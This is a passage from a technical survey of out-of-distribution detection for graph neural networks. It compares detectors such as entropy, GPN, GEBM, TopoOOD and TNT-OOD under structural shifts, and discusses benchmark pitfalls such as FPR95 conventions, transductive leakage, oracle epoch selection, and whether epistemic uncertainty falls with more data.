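The PageRank $\pi_i$ is the share of time that a random walk spends at node $i$. At each step, the walk follows a random edge with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise restarts at a node chosen according to $p$. For the popularity split, the walk restarts at any node with equal probability, and the nodes with the highest PageRank are ID. For the locality split, it always restarts at the node with the highest ordinary PageRank, so the ID nodes form a compact region around that node.

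In the three-paper chain, where A links to B and B links to C, ordinary PageRank with $\alpha=0.15$ is 0.49 for B and 0.26 for each of the others. If the walk always restarts at A, the values for A, B and C become 0.35, 0.46 and 0.20. C now scores lower than A because it is farther from the starting point, even though both have the same ordinary PageRank.

The density split uses the clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a node's neighbours link to each other:

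$$c_i=\frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours and $\gamma_i$ is the number of edges between them. Four neighbours can have at most six edges between them, so if they have two, the coefficient is 1/3. Nodes with high coefficients are in-distribution (ID).

Bazhenov and colleagues train on 30% of all nodes, chosen at random from the ID half, and keep 10% for validation and 10% for testing. From the OOD half, they set aside the 10% closest to the ID nodes and test on the remaining 40%, which leaves a gap between training and OOD test nodes.

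Of the splits, the popularity split changes the number of neighbours most, and the locality split changes the mix of classes most. A locality test can therefore partly resemble a test that leaves out a class.

### Entropy detects two of the three shifts

The simplest detector in these experiments is the entropy of a three-layer GCN's predictions. The table gives its AUROC in percent, with the relative loss of accuracy from ID to OOD nodes in brackets. OGB-Products is a co-purchase graph with 2.4 million nodes.

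| Graph | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 88.52 (10.01%) | 86.48 (21.95%) | 44.24 (7.91%) |
| Amazon Photo | 92.05 (8.54%) | 93.29 (30.93%) | 41.08 (3.58%) |
| Coauthor CS | 83.25 (3.13%) | 85.74 (1.22%) | 50.91 (4.86%) |
| Coauthor Physics | 86.60 (3.42%) | 87.73 (4.75%) | 37.50 (1.41%) |
| CoraML | 75.67 (3.94%) | 87.13 (14.61%) | 81.55 (17.09%) |
| Citeseer | 68.01 (0.02%) | 89.89 (26.51%) | 66.90 (8.39%) |
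| PubMed | 68.60 (3.23%) | 66.34 (5.71%) | 58.60 (0.78%) |
| OGB-Products | 88.50 (2.86%) | 88.56 (2.83%) | 36.00 (0.12%) |
| Average | 81.40 (4.39%) | 85.65 (13.56%) | 52.10 (5.52%) |

The locality shift reduces classification accuracy the most. On Amazon Photo, accuracy falls from 93.73% on ID nodes to 64.73% on OOD nodes. Entropy usually distinguishes OOD nodes from ID nodes in such cases, but under the density shift it does little better than chance on average.

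Bazhenov and colleagues attribute the density result to standard GNNs being unable to count triangles. For example, six nodes can form either one ring or two separate triangles. Every node has two neighbours in both graphs, so if all the nodes have the same features, a GCN gives them all the same output, even though the clustering coefficient is 0 in the ring and 1 in the triangles. Distinctive features can reveal triangles indirectly, because a node's information travels around a triangle and returns to it after three layers, but training a classifier to predict topics does little to make it use this signal.

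An inability to detect triangles would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not 37.50% on Coauthor Physics or 81.55% on CoraML. The number of neighbours probably explains much of the difference. A node with one neighbour has a clustering coefficient of zero, and a node with hundreds usually has a low one because few of its neighbours link to each other. The OOD half can therefore contain both nodes with few neighbours and hubs. If a GCN is more confident about hubs, a large share of them in the OOD half pulls AUROC below 50%. Papers in CoraML have only about five neighbours on average, so its OOD half probably contains mostly papers with few neighbours, for which entropy is high.

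Entropy also tends to rise more where the shift makes classification harder. Across the eight graphs, the rank correlation between the AUROC for density and the loss of accuracy is 0.74. The same pattern appears when Bazhenov and colleagues make a larger share of the graph ID. These are the averages over the eight graphs, in the same format:

| Share of nodes that are ID | Popularity | Locality | Density |
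|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.40 (4.39%) | 85.65 (13.56%) | 52.10 (5.52%) |
| 70% | 81.45 (3.28%) | 78.71 (4.65%) | 54.35 (6.17%) |
| 90% | 79.32 (6.36%) | 72.95 (1.02%) | 63.21 (10.60%) |

With 90% of nodes in the ID group, the training nodes cover most regions of the graph, so distance from the starting point hardly affects accuracy and the distance shift is harder to detect. Under the density shift, however, the OOD nodes are now those with the very lowest coefficients, accuracy on them is worse, and entropy detects them better. A low AUROC matters less when the classifier is almost as accurate on OOD nodes as on ID nodes.

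### When a low degree passes for uncertainty

Detectors can succeed at the popularity split for a reason that has nothing to do with uncertainty. Give every node the same confidence score of 1, so that the score contains no information, and apply one step of the GCN's symmetric averaging. Let all of a node's neighbours have degree 10, counting self-loops. A node with degree 2 then gets

$$\frac12+\frac1{\sqrt{2\cdot10}}\approx0.72,$$

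and a node with degree 20 gets

$$\frac1{20}+\frac{19}{\sqrt{20\cdot10}}\approx1.39.$$

The hub's "confidence" score is now almost twice the obscure node's. PageRank rises with degree, so this meaningless score would separate popular from unpopular nodes well. An ordinary mean over neighbours would leave every score at 1.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues say this is why many baselines do well when the OOD nodes are those with low PageRank. The PageRank shift is the only one of their seven to which GEBM, their combination of energies at several scales, is less sensitive than other methods. They question whether a detector should be more uncertain about a node just because it has few links, and they chose not to add a term to GEBM to have this effect.

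Their objection has some support in the results of Bazhenov and colleagues. On Citeseer, unpopular papers are as easy to classify as popular ones, but entropy still separates the two groups with an AUROC of 68.01%. On OGB-Products, the AUROC is 88.50%, although accuracy drops by only 2.86%. On Amazon Computers, however, accuracy drops by 10.01%, so extra uncertainty about unpopular products is reasonable there. Predictions from few neighbours are also noisier, so some of the effect of degree is legitimate. Finding poorly connected nodes does not in itself require a detector, since a user can count their edges.

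### Why GPN loses its lead

Bazhenov and colleagues compare entropy with five other methods: GPN, NatPN, an ensemble of each, and an ensemble of GCNs. The GCN ensemble's score is how much its members disagree. NatPN (Natural Posterior Network) estimates evidence from a density, as GPN does, but computes it from representations that already mix in neighbours' features. Each cell gives a method's average rank among the six (lower is better), then its mean AUROC. The density ranks and the mean AUROCs are averages of the published results for seven graphs, excluding OGB-Products.

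| Measure | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.4 (80.4%) | 2.1 (85.2%) | 4.0 (54.4%) |
| GCN ensemble | 2.1 (77.5%) | 1.1 (89.1%) | 2.7 (58.7%) |
| GPN | 3.3 (70.6%) | 3.9 (75.0%) | 4.3 (56.0%) |
| NatPN | 5.3 (54.1%) | 4.1 (68.9%) | 2.9 (56.6%) |

The ensemble is the best choice under locality, ranking first on six of the seven graphs. Its members learn from one region of the graph and may generalise differently to distant regions, so their disagreement can help detect distant nodes. Unpopular nodes may be noisy instead of unfamiliar, in which case all members can give similarly ambiguous predictions. This would explain why ordinary entropy detects them better. Under density, the ensemble has the best rank, but its AUROC on Coauthor Physics is only 36.15%, which is worse than chance.

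The ranking of the measures can be quite different with left-out classes. On Amazon Photo, Fuchsgruber and colleagues report an AUROC of 87.3% for GPN, 80.3% for ensemble disagreement and 74.6% for entropy. On CoraML, they report 88.1% for GPN and only 73.9% for ensemble disagreement.

GPN's design explains much of the reversal. A left-out class usually has unfamiliar features and forms clusters, so little evidence reaches its nodes. An obscure paper on a known topic has ordinary features and usually ordinary neighbours. The weights in GPN's averaging sum to 1, so if every node's features provide ten counts of evidence, every node still has ten after averaging, whether it has one neighbour or a hundred. Unlike a GCN, GPN therefore cannot use degree to recognise unpopular nodes. This is a disadvantage in the popularity test, but it may be right if those nodes are no harder to classify.

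GPN detects locality shifts better when they also introduce unfamiliar features or classes. This may be why its AUROC is 90.90% on Amazon Photo but 64.84% on Coauthor CS, where the locality shift reduces the GCN's accuracy by only 1.22%.

### Does better classification make a shift harder to detect?

Bazhenov and colleagues also changed the GCN to make it more robust. They replaced the first of its three graph layers with a layer that processes each node separately, added skip connections, and replaced its averaging with GraphSAGE's. These changes give a node's own features a more independent role.

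Under popularity shifts, the new architecture had higher OOD accuracy than the old one on five of seven graphs and about the same on the other two. Entropy became worse at detecting OOD nodes on all seven, and its mean AUROC fell from 80.4% to 59.1%. Under locality shifts, accuracy improved on three graphs and worsened on two, while detection worsened on six and mean AUROC fell from 85.2% to 73.7%.

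They suggest this is evidence of a trade-off. To classify shifted nodes well, a network must represent them much like in-distribution nodes, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. Invariant learning methods deliberately make the representations similar.

Detection also got worse where classification did not improve, which the trade-off does not explain. The table shows four such cases, in percent.

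| Graph and shift | OOD accuracy, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers, locality | 72.62 → 63.67 | 86.48 → 74.09 |
| Amazon Photo, locality | 64.73 → 57.41 | 93.29 → 83.09 |
| CoraML, popularity | 82.42 → 82.55 | 75.67 → 55.66 |
| Citeseer, popularity | 72.42 → 71.73 | 68.01 → 54.36 |

The change in how neighbours are averaged is a more likely cause. GraphSAGE usually takes an ordinary mean over neighbours, so the size of its output does not depend directly on degree. If detection of unpopular nodes with the old GCN relied largely on their low degree, switching to GraphSAGE would remove that signal, whether or not it classified those nodes better.

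The density results also fit this account. Detection got worse on the three citation graphs but improved on the other four. It rose from 41.08% to 51.36% on Amazon Photo, for example, and from 37.50% to 44.13% on Coauthor Physics. Removing a misleading degree signal would improve detection where the OOD half contains many hubs. But the experiment changed three parts of the network at once, so it does not show which one was responsible.

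The ensemble is a counterexample to a general trade-off between accuracy and detection. Under the locality shift, it improved both compared with the single GCN on five of the six graphs with usable accuracy figures. Coauthor Physics is excluded because its accuracy figures repeat those for Coauthor CS. On Citeseer, OOD accuracy rose from 57.03% to 64.71% and AUROC from 89.89% to 98.18%. The ensemble and the single GCN use different detection scores, but training several copies of the same network can improve both tasks.

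### A shift in homophily

Fuchsgruber and colleagues test another kind of structural shift by calculating the fraction of each node's neighbours that share its class. They treat the half of the nodes with the lowest fractions as OOD and remove them from the training graph. The classifier therefore learns from papers that mostly cite their own topic and must then label papers that cite other topics. These are the AUROCs in percent:

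| Measure | CoraML | Amazon Photo | Coauthor CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 71.3 | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 68.5 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| GPN, total evidence | 51.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Energy | 71.2 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| GNNSafe | 73.1 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| GEBM | 76.7 | 68.3 | 69.5 |

GPN's total evidence is close to useless here. The neighbours of a low-homophily node tend to provide evidence for different classes. Under GPN's axioms, such conflict is aleatoric uncertainty and doesn't reduce the total. GPN's aleatoric score, based on the probability of the predicted class, does better, at 66.9%, 65.9% and 61.3% on the three graphs. Whether the poor result for total evidence is a failure depends on whether such conflict is a lack of knowledge, the question disputed earlier.

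GEBM does better because conflicting neighbours raise its local energy. In the ablation study, local energy alone had an AUROC of 79.8% on the homophily shift, compared with 68.9% for group energy and 63.9% for independent energy. The full GEBM combines all three scores, which lowers its AUROC on this shift to 73.1% but makes it more sensitive to other shifts.

GEBM's advantage over simpler measures is modest. On Coauthor CS, it leads ensemble disagreement by 0.4 points. A GCN tends to misclassify nodes whose neighbours belong to other classes, so a good score in this test may come from detecting likely errors rather than novelty.

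GEBM still leads with other architectures, although AUROC is lower. With GraphSAGE, GEBM reaches 62.7%, compared with 53.2% for energy and 51.1% for GNNSafe. With GAT, GEBM and energy are almost equal (72.6% and 72.1%).

### Measuring disagreement between neighbours

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping*, make disagreement the main signal. Their detector, TopoOOD, calculates the Dirichlet energy of a neighbourhood, which has nothing to do with the Dirichlet distribution in GPN. For the nodes $N_k(v)$ within $k$ edges of $v$, it is

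$$E_k(v)=\frac12\sum_{i,j\in N_k(v)}A_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1+d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{1+d_j}}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the logit vector of node $i$. The value is high when connected nodes have different logits.

If a node and its two neighbours all have degree 2 and logits (4, 0), the Dirichlet energy is 0. If the neighbours instead have logits (0, 4), each edge contributes $32/3$, for a total of 21.3. GNNSafe gives the node the same score in both cases, because the ordinary energy of every node is −4.02 in both.

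As $k$ grows, the neighbourhoods of different nodes overlap until they cover the same part of the graph and have the same energy. TopoOOD avoids this by starting with the energy at $k=1$ and then averaging it over neighbours using GNNSafe's update rule, so nearby nodes have more influence than distant ones. TopoOOD therefore differs from GNNSafe mainly in the score it propagates.

Bao and colleagues prove that Dirichlet energy is higher on average around OOD nodes, assuming that ID and OOD nodes have logits of similar size and neighbourhoods with similar numbers of nodes, and that OOD logits are more scattered. The proof also assumes that the average dissimilarity between an ID node and an OOD node is the same as between two OOD nodes, which doesn't follow from the other assumptions.

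If every node in an OOD cluster has logits of (0, 0), the logits don't differ between neighbors, so the cluster's Dirichlet energy is 0, the lowest possible value. Ordinary energy would reflect the weak support. Dirichlet energy also depends on degree. An edge between nodes of degree 2 and degree 20 adds 2.06 even if both have logits of (4, 0).

TopoOOD's tests split graphs by three structural properties. Triangleness is another name for the clustering coefficient. Squareness measures how often two neighbours of a node share another neighbour, which completes a square. Cliqueness counts the maximal cliques that contain the node, where a clique is a group whose members all link to each other. Nodes with high values count as ID for all three properties. Bao and colleagues use roughly a third of each graph as ID nodes, a third as example outliers for training, and a third for OOD testing.

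TopoOOD reached an average AUROC of 91.8% on triangleness, 94.4% on squareness and 97.8% on cliqueness across Amazon Photo, Coauthor CS and Coauthor Physics. GNNSafe++, which trains on the same outliers, reached 60.8%, 75.9% and 94.9%. This suggests that disagreement is a much better signal for triangleness and squareness. Cliqueness probably rises with degree, because a node needs many neighbours to belong to many cliques, and averages of ordinary energy already do well on it. The Mahalanobis score, which does not use outliers, did much better on triangleness (85.3%) than on cliqueness (44.0%).

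TopoOOD's scores are weaker evidence about unknown shifts. Its training outliers come from the middle of the same ranking as the OOD test nodes, so the detector learns the direction of the shift, which a user would have to know in advance. Bao and colleagues also tune the number of updates separately for each test, between 5 and 50 for the structural tests.

The difficulty of these tests also depends on the setup. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.29% on triangleness in Amazon Photo, but entropy had 41.08% when Bazhenov and colleagues split the same graph by the same property. Making 70% of the nodes in-distribution raised entropy's AUROC only to 47.27%, so the different proportions of in-distribution nodes probably explain little of the gap. The networks and the choice of training nodes also differ.

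### Changing the edges or swapping the texts

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Meets Topology*, change the graph itself. Their benchmark, TextTopoOOD, covers 11 graphs whose nodes have text, and it includes three kinds of mismatch between text and structure:

- Rewiring replaces some of the edges with random ones. The probability of a new edge depends on the classes of the two nodes.
- Semantic connection links nodes according to the similarity of their texts, with a threshold at a chosen percentile.
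- Text swapping exchanges the texts of pairs of nodes but keeps the edges.

The altered graph is a separate copy, as in GNNSafe's altered-structure test, so no edge joins an ID node to an OOD node.

They also propose a detector, TNT-OOD, which compares a representation of each node's text with one that takes the graph into account, and raises the energy score when the two don't match. It then propagates the scores as GNNSafe does. The table gives AUROC in percent.

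| Change | Cora: energy | Cora: GNNSafe | Cora: TNT-OOD | Citeseer: energy | Citeseer: GNNSafe | Citeseer: TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rewiring | 74.01 | 81.45 | 79.08 | 70.96 | 71.55 | 71.91 |
| Strong rewiring | 84.21 | 97.03 | 97.42 | 78.74 | 92.08 | 94.68 |
| Semantic, 75th percentile | 85.97 | 97.52 | 97.33 | 81.61 | 91.04 | 93.98 |
| Semantic, 95th percentile | 68.14 | 87.90 | 85.82 | 55.90 | 69.31 | 70.29 |
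| Texts swapped between classes | 90.50 | 96.20 | 97.10 | 85.63 | 89.71 | 93.12 |
| Texts swapped within a class | 54.24 | 56.71 | 66.71 | 59.77 | 60.83 | 75.89 |

Propagation helps in every row, as expected when the two groups share no edges. The semantic shift is harder to detect at the higher threshold, probably because edges then join papers with very similar texts. Their average still resembles a single topic, so the classifier stays confident.

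When two papers on the same topic swap texts, each paper's new text still fits its neighbours' topic. Energy and GNNSafe therefore have almost nothing to detect, and it is debatable whether they should flag such swaps. TNT-OOD detects some of them by comparing text and structure directly.

Shifts can also be easier to detect in combination. On Citeseer, TNT-OOD had an AUROC of 71.91% for mild rewiring alone, 84.23% for mixing other nodes' features into the text features alone, and 94.12% for both changes together.

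Propagation was less reliable across the full benchmark, which also includes changes to features, left-out classes and later papers. It raised energy's average AUROC on six of the 11 graphs and lowered it on five. The largest drop was on Arxiv, from 76.96% to 37.13%. Mixed edges can't be the whole explanation, because propagation also lowered AUROC from 79.59% to 46.08% in one feature-only test, where the OOD nodes are in a separate copy of the graph. The influence of hubs on their neighbours' energies, a possible cause of GNNSafe's losses in the DeGEM experiments, may also contribute. Wang and colleagues note that a user cannot usually tune propagation at test time. TNT-OOD scored 77.99% on Arxiv without propagation and 47.65% with it.

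### Calibration is a separate problem

A detector can rank nodes correctly even if the classifier's probabilities are misleading. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, when it gives its predicted class a probability of 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time. If a classifier gives every ID node a top probability of 0.94 and every OOD node 0.93, the ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 100%. But if its accuracy is 94% on ID nodes and 65% on OOD nodes, which is roughly the drop under the locality shift on Amazon Photo, it is overconfident by 28 points on the OOD nodes.

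The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant chosen on validation nodes. If those nodes are all ID, the constant may be wrong after a shift. Fuchsgruber and colleagues cite earlier findings that GNNs are often underconfident on ID nodes but can be overconfident on distant inputs. Sharpening all predictions to correct the underconfidence would make the overconfidence worse. GEBM corrects neither problem because it leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

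### Measures and shifts compared

The table combines the experiments above and gives mean AUROC in percent. The means for popularity, locality and density cover seven graphs, those for homophily, triangleness and cliqueness cover three graphs, and those for rewiring cover three strengths on Cora and Citeseer. Because the setups differ, only comparisons within a column are meaningful. An asterisk marks detectors that trained on example outliers, and a dash marks combinations without a figure here. The first row uses entropy in the first four columns and maximum softmax probability in the others.

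| Measure | Popularity | Locality | Density | Homophily | Triangleness | Cliqueness | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or softmax | 80.4 | 85.2 | 54.4 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 77.5 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 67.6 | – | – | – |
| GPN | 70.6 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 53.5 | 64.1 | – |
| Mahalanobis | – | – | – | – | 85.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 |
| Energy | – | – | – | 63.9 | – | – | 75.8 |
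| GNNSafe or GNNSafe++ | – | – | – | 65.3 | 60.8* | 94.9* | 83.8 |
| GEBM | – | – | – | 71.5 | – | – | – |
| TopoOOD | – | – | – | – | 91.8* | 97.8* | – |
| TNT-OOD | – | – | – | – | – | – | 83.9 |

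## What detection benchmarks can and cannot show

AUROC measures how well a score ranks nodes, but a detector in use also needs a threshold to determine which ones to flag. A detector with a decent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

### From a ranking to a number of alarms

FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. Wu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD nodes missed when the threshold accepts 95% of ID nodes. If OOD is the positive class instead, the threshold catches 95% of OOD nodes, and FPR95 is the share of ID nodes wrongly flagged. The two versions can differ a lot. If ID scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, FPR95 is 25% under the first convention and 61% under the second.

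On Arxiv, GNNSafe has an FPR95 of 87.01%, the mean of 89.44% for papers from 2018, 88.02% for 2019 and 83.57% for 2020. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID papers therefore also accepts about 87% of OOD papers. With 9,500 ID papers and 500 OOD papers, the detector would flag 475 ID papers and 65 OOD papers, and miss the other 435 OOD papers. Only 12% of the flagged papers would be OOD, which is a little better than the 5% expected from flagging papers at random.

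The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common OOD nodes are. The table gives this share at the same threshold for GNNSafe on Arxiv, GNNSafe++ on Twitch (FPR95 of 33.57%) and a hypothetical detector that catches every OOD node.

| Share of nodes that are OOD | GNNSafe, Arxiv | GNNSafe++, Twitch | Catches every OOD node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 93% | 95% |
| 5% | 12% | 41% | 51% |
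| 1% | 3% | 12% | 17% |

FPR95 is measured at a threshold that flags 5% of ID nodes. If OOD nodes are rare, most of the flagged nodes are therefore false alarms, even when the detector has a low FPR95. A user would need a stricter threshold, and FPR95 does not measure how many OOD nodes the detector would still catch there.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. In the altered-structure test on Cora, GNNSafe had an AUROC of 87.52%, compared with 75.88% for an energy detector with outlier exposure but no propagation. Yet GNNSafe had the worse FPR95, at 73.15% against 67.73%.

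Many papers report a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the mix of in-distribution and OOD nodes in the test. ODIN did little better than chance on Arxiv papers from both 2019 and 2020, with AUROCs of 53.95% and 55.78%. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 56.07% for 2019 but 87.41% for 2020, presumably because the 2020 test has far fewer OOD papers. A high value can therefore result from the mix of nodes even when the detector is poor.

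### OOD nodes that take part in training

Transductive training can also make a benchmark unrealistic, because it leaks information about the OOD nodes to the model before the test. This leak can make detection easier or harder. Suppose C, the OOD paper in the three-paper chain, contains a word that no ID paper uses. Inductive training gives the network no reason to associate the word with any topic. In transductive training, the word enters the representation of C's neighbour B, so the network can learn to treat it as a sign of B's topic. The network may then classify C with more confidence, which makes C harder to detect.

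Leakage can also help an evidential model detect the left-out classes, which may be why GPN and S-BGCN beat GEBM on two datasets in the transductive tests of Fuchsgruber and colleagues. For example, S-BGCN's GKDE estimate also covers unlabelled nodes, so if the loss includes them, the model is trained directly to assign little evidence to the left-out classes. In the inductive tests, GEBM had the best average rank among epistemic measures on all eight datasets, between 2.5 and 3.8, while GPN's was between 5.3 and 7.2. The choice between transductive and inductive testing can therefore change which method looks best.

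The leak's effect on the AUROC of a single detector is harder to determine. For GPN on left-out classes, Fuchsgruber and colleagues report 88.1% on CoraML, 87.3% on Amazon Photo and 88.3% on Coauthor CS with inductive training. Meneghini and colleagues report 83.7%, 89.2% and 93.1% on the same datasets with transductive training. The transductive results are lower on CoraML and higher on the other two datasets, but the two experiments also differ in their data splits and tuning.

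The description of a test can leave it unclear whether the OOD nodes were in the graph during training. Wu and colleagues describe the OOD nodes in their single-graph tests as unseen during training, which could mean that the nodes were absent or only that their labels were. Fuchsgruber and colleagues include that work among the transductive studies that allow leakage.

### Picking the best epoch on the test data

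Researchers can also let the test data influence a result after training has finished, when they choose which epoch (one pass over the data) to report. The AUROC on test nodes goes up and down between epochs, so this choice can change the reported result.

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in a related task, graph anomaly detection, which looks for rare nodes such as fraudulent accounts. Unlike most OOD detectors, the methods they tested train on some labelled anomalies. Each model trained on 50 anomalies from one class and 5% of the normal nodes, then had to find anomalies of that class and any others in the graph.

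The paper that introduces the OUTPOST detector compares it with two existing methods, DEMO and NSReg, using the same ten random seeds and data splits for all three. Every run is scored in two ways. The oracle rule reports the highest test AUROC of any epoch. The validation rule reports the test AUROC at the epoch that did best on separate validation nodes, a choice a user could also make.

The oracle rule favors methods whose scores vary more between epochs. Suppose a method's AUROC varies independently over ten epochs around a mean of 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will be about 83.1% on average. For a method with the same mean but twice the standard deviation, the best would average about 86.2%, although the method is no better at a typical epoch.

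The table shows the gain from the oracle rule in percentage points. The values for DEMO and NSReg are differences between the published averages.

| Graphs | Source of the anomalies | OUTPOST | DEMO | NSReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, Computers, Coauthor CS | small classes relabelled as anomalies | 4.5 to 8.0 | 5.1 to 11.4 | 4.1 to 8.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | small classes relabelled as anomalies | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
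| ogbn-mag | small classes relabelled as anomalies | 2.0 | – | – |
| Yelp, Amazon, T-Finance | real fraud labels | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 1.4 |

The oracle rule's gains over the validation rule are large only on the three smaller relabelled graphs, where they exceed most of the differences between methods and the choice of rule can change which method ranks first. On Computers, OUTPOST leads NSReg by 85.1% to 83.7% under the oracle rule but trails by 77.1% to 78.5% under the validation rule. On Photo, DEMO leads with 88.8% under the oracle rule but comes last with 77.4% under the validation rule. The same method leads under both rules on the other five graphs where all three methods ran.

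The oracle rule can also make a component look more useful than it is. OUTPOST uses pseudo-labelling, training on its own confident predictions for unlabelled nodes. On Photo, removing pseudo-labelling and a related filter lowered performance by 3.8 points under the oracle rule but only 1.5 under the validation rule, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant.

Pseudo-labelling did not help on real fraud. Removing it raised AUROC by 0.6 points on Yelp and 1.0 on T-Finance. The fraudulent nodes in T-Finance are about as clustered as the relabelled anomalies, so clustering alone does not explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues suggest that confident predictions about a relabelled class are mostly right because the class is a coherent group by construction, whereas real fraud may not be. Left-out-class tests are built in much the same way, so a gain in those tests may not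 carry over to the unfamiliar nodes that users meet in practice. But three fraud graphs are too few to rule out other differences between the datasets as the explanation.

The size of the oracle gain does not necessarily apply to every OOD paper. Wu and colleagues, for example, choose the epoch with the lowest classification loss on ID validation nodes, which needs no OOD data, while OODGAT and GOE-LLM used OOD nodes for validation.

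Small differences are also less reliable than they look. When Hossain and colleagues compared two settings of a method over three seeds, the standard error of the difference in validation AUROC was 0.4 to 0.8 points. When they used ten seeds to retest three settings that had looked better than the default, only one still looked better. Several comparisons in earlier sections depend on smaller gaps, such as EDBD's lead of 0.1 to 0.2 points over GNNSafe on left-out classes.

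Tables that mix new runs with baseline figures copied from earlier papers can also rank methods in the wrong order, because a method's score can change when it is rerun. DEMO's AUROC in the new runs was 6.6 points below its published value on Computers and 2.0 points above it on Coauthor CS. NSReg scored 3.7 to 9.7 points higher than published on all four graphs that had a published figure.

### Does a good detector measure epistemic uncertainty?

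Even a careful benchmark tests only whether a score separates ID from OOD nodes. Papers often take good detection as evidence that the score measures epistemic uncertainty. If that inference is sound, the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty should usually be the best detector. Meneghini and colleagues found that it often was not on PubMed. The table gives AUROC in percent for the total, aleatoric and epistemic scores, in that order.

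| Model | Left-out classes | Coin-toss features | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUQ-GNN, GCN layers | 71.7 / 71.7 / 59.1 | 61.3 / 61.3 / 55.4 | 93.6 / 85.8 / 94.5 |
| GPN | 73.0 / 73.0 / 76.9 | 59.3 / 59.3 / 63.8 | 56.0 / 56.0 / 64.2 |
| GPN-LOP | 74.8 / 78.1 / 65.1 | 57.8 / 44.6 / 68.9 | 69.6 / 58.8 / 76.7 |
| S-BGCN with GKDE | 62.5 / 62.7 / 50.0 | 64.6 / 67.9 / 28.8 | 34.2 / 0.1 / 100.0 |

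Total uncertainty detects left-out classes better than epistemic uncertainty in CUQ-GNN, but worse in GPN. S-BGCN is the most extreme case, with an epistemic score that detects Gaussian noise perfectly but does far worse than random guessing on features set by coin tosses.

A detector can be useful without measuring epistemic uncertainty, that is, a lack of knowledge. Papers from a left-out topic may resemble a mixture of known topics, and an aleatoric score will then find them. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should also be high for an in-distribution paper from a topic with few training examples, but a detection benchmark would count this as a mistake.

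### Uncertainty that should shrink as the graph grows

Meneghini and colleagues propose a more direct test: retrain a model on larger and larger graphs from the same source and check whether its epistemic uncertainty falls. By definition, epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data.

The test requires graphs "from the same source" to come from a projective process, in which generating a large graph and keeping some of its nodes gives the same distribution as generating the small graph directly. Suppose instead that a random process links nodes so that each has five neighbours on average, whatever the size of the graph. If we generate a graph of 2,000 nodes and delete half of them at random, the remaining nodes have only about 2.5 neighbours each on average, while nodes in a graph of 1,000 generated directly have five. The larger graph is therefore not just the smaller one with more data.

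The training, validation and test sets must grow in the same way, with each larger set containing the smaller one. A model passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Its average epistemic uncertainty never rises in expectation as the graph grows, and it falls at some point.
2. With unlimited data, its distribution over class probabilities shrinks to a single point, the best possible prediction for each node.

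Without the second condition, a model could become certain of the wrong probabilities. If the condition holds, epistemic uncertainty goes to zero and only the true aleatoric uncertainty remains.

The graphs came from two projective processes. In one, every node has a hidden position $U$ between 0 and 1, and two nodes are linked with probability $e^{-15|U_i-U_j|}$, which is 22% at a distance of 0.1 and about 1% at 0.3. The other process divides the nodes into seven blocks, with links much more likely within a block than between blocks. In both, a node's class and features depend on its position, with some noise. Each process produced 20 sequences of six graphs, with 500 to 10,000 nodes each.

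### Why evidential models fail the test

The problem with models such as GPN is in the training loss, which is the expected cross-entropy minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. If $\eta_c$ is the true probability of class $c$ for a node, the distribution that minimises this loss is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac1\lambda\sum_c\eta_c\log p_c\right)=\prod_c p_c^{\eta_c/\lambda},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_c=1+\frac{\eta_c}{\lambda}.$$

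Since the $\eta_c$ sum to 1, the total count is $C+1/\lambda$, which does not depend on the number of nodes or labels. For a node with true class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best possible model gives counts of (701, 301) with $\lambda=0.001$ and (71, 31) with $\lambda=0.01$. The standard deviation of the first class's probability is 0.014 in the first case and 0.045 in the second, regardless of the amount of data.

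A user could reduce $\lambda$ as the graph grows, but uncertainty would then fall at a rate the user chose. GPN-LOP has the same problem. Its epistemic uncertainty stays above zero even if all the pooled distributions have the same mean, because each has a limited total count.

S-BGCN is different because its GKDE estimate adds evidence for every nearby label. In the first kind of synthetic graph, an average node has 62 neighbours when there are 500 nodes and 1,245 when there are 10,000. If 5% of these neighbours are labelled and each labelled one adds 0.24 counts of evidence, direct neighbours contribute about 0.7 counts in the smaller graph and 15 in the larger one. Uncertainty can therefore fall as the graph grows, but the prediction does not necessarily get closer to the right one, because the evidence depends on the labels of nearby nodes and a fixed rule for distance. S-BGCN also measures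 uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network, and the resulting variation does not necessarily disappear with more data.

The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. As the graphs grew, epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant for GPN, GPN-LOP and CUQ-GNN. It fell for S-BGCN but was still clearly above zero at 10,000 nodes. Changing $\lambda$ also changed the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty on the same graph, although the ambiguity of the data stayed the same.

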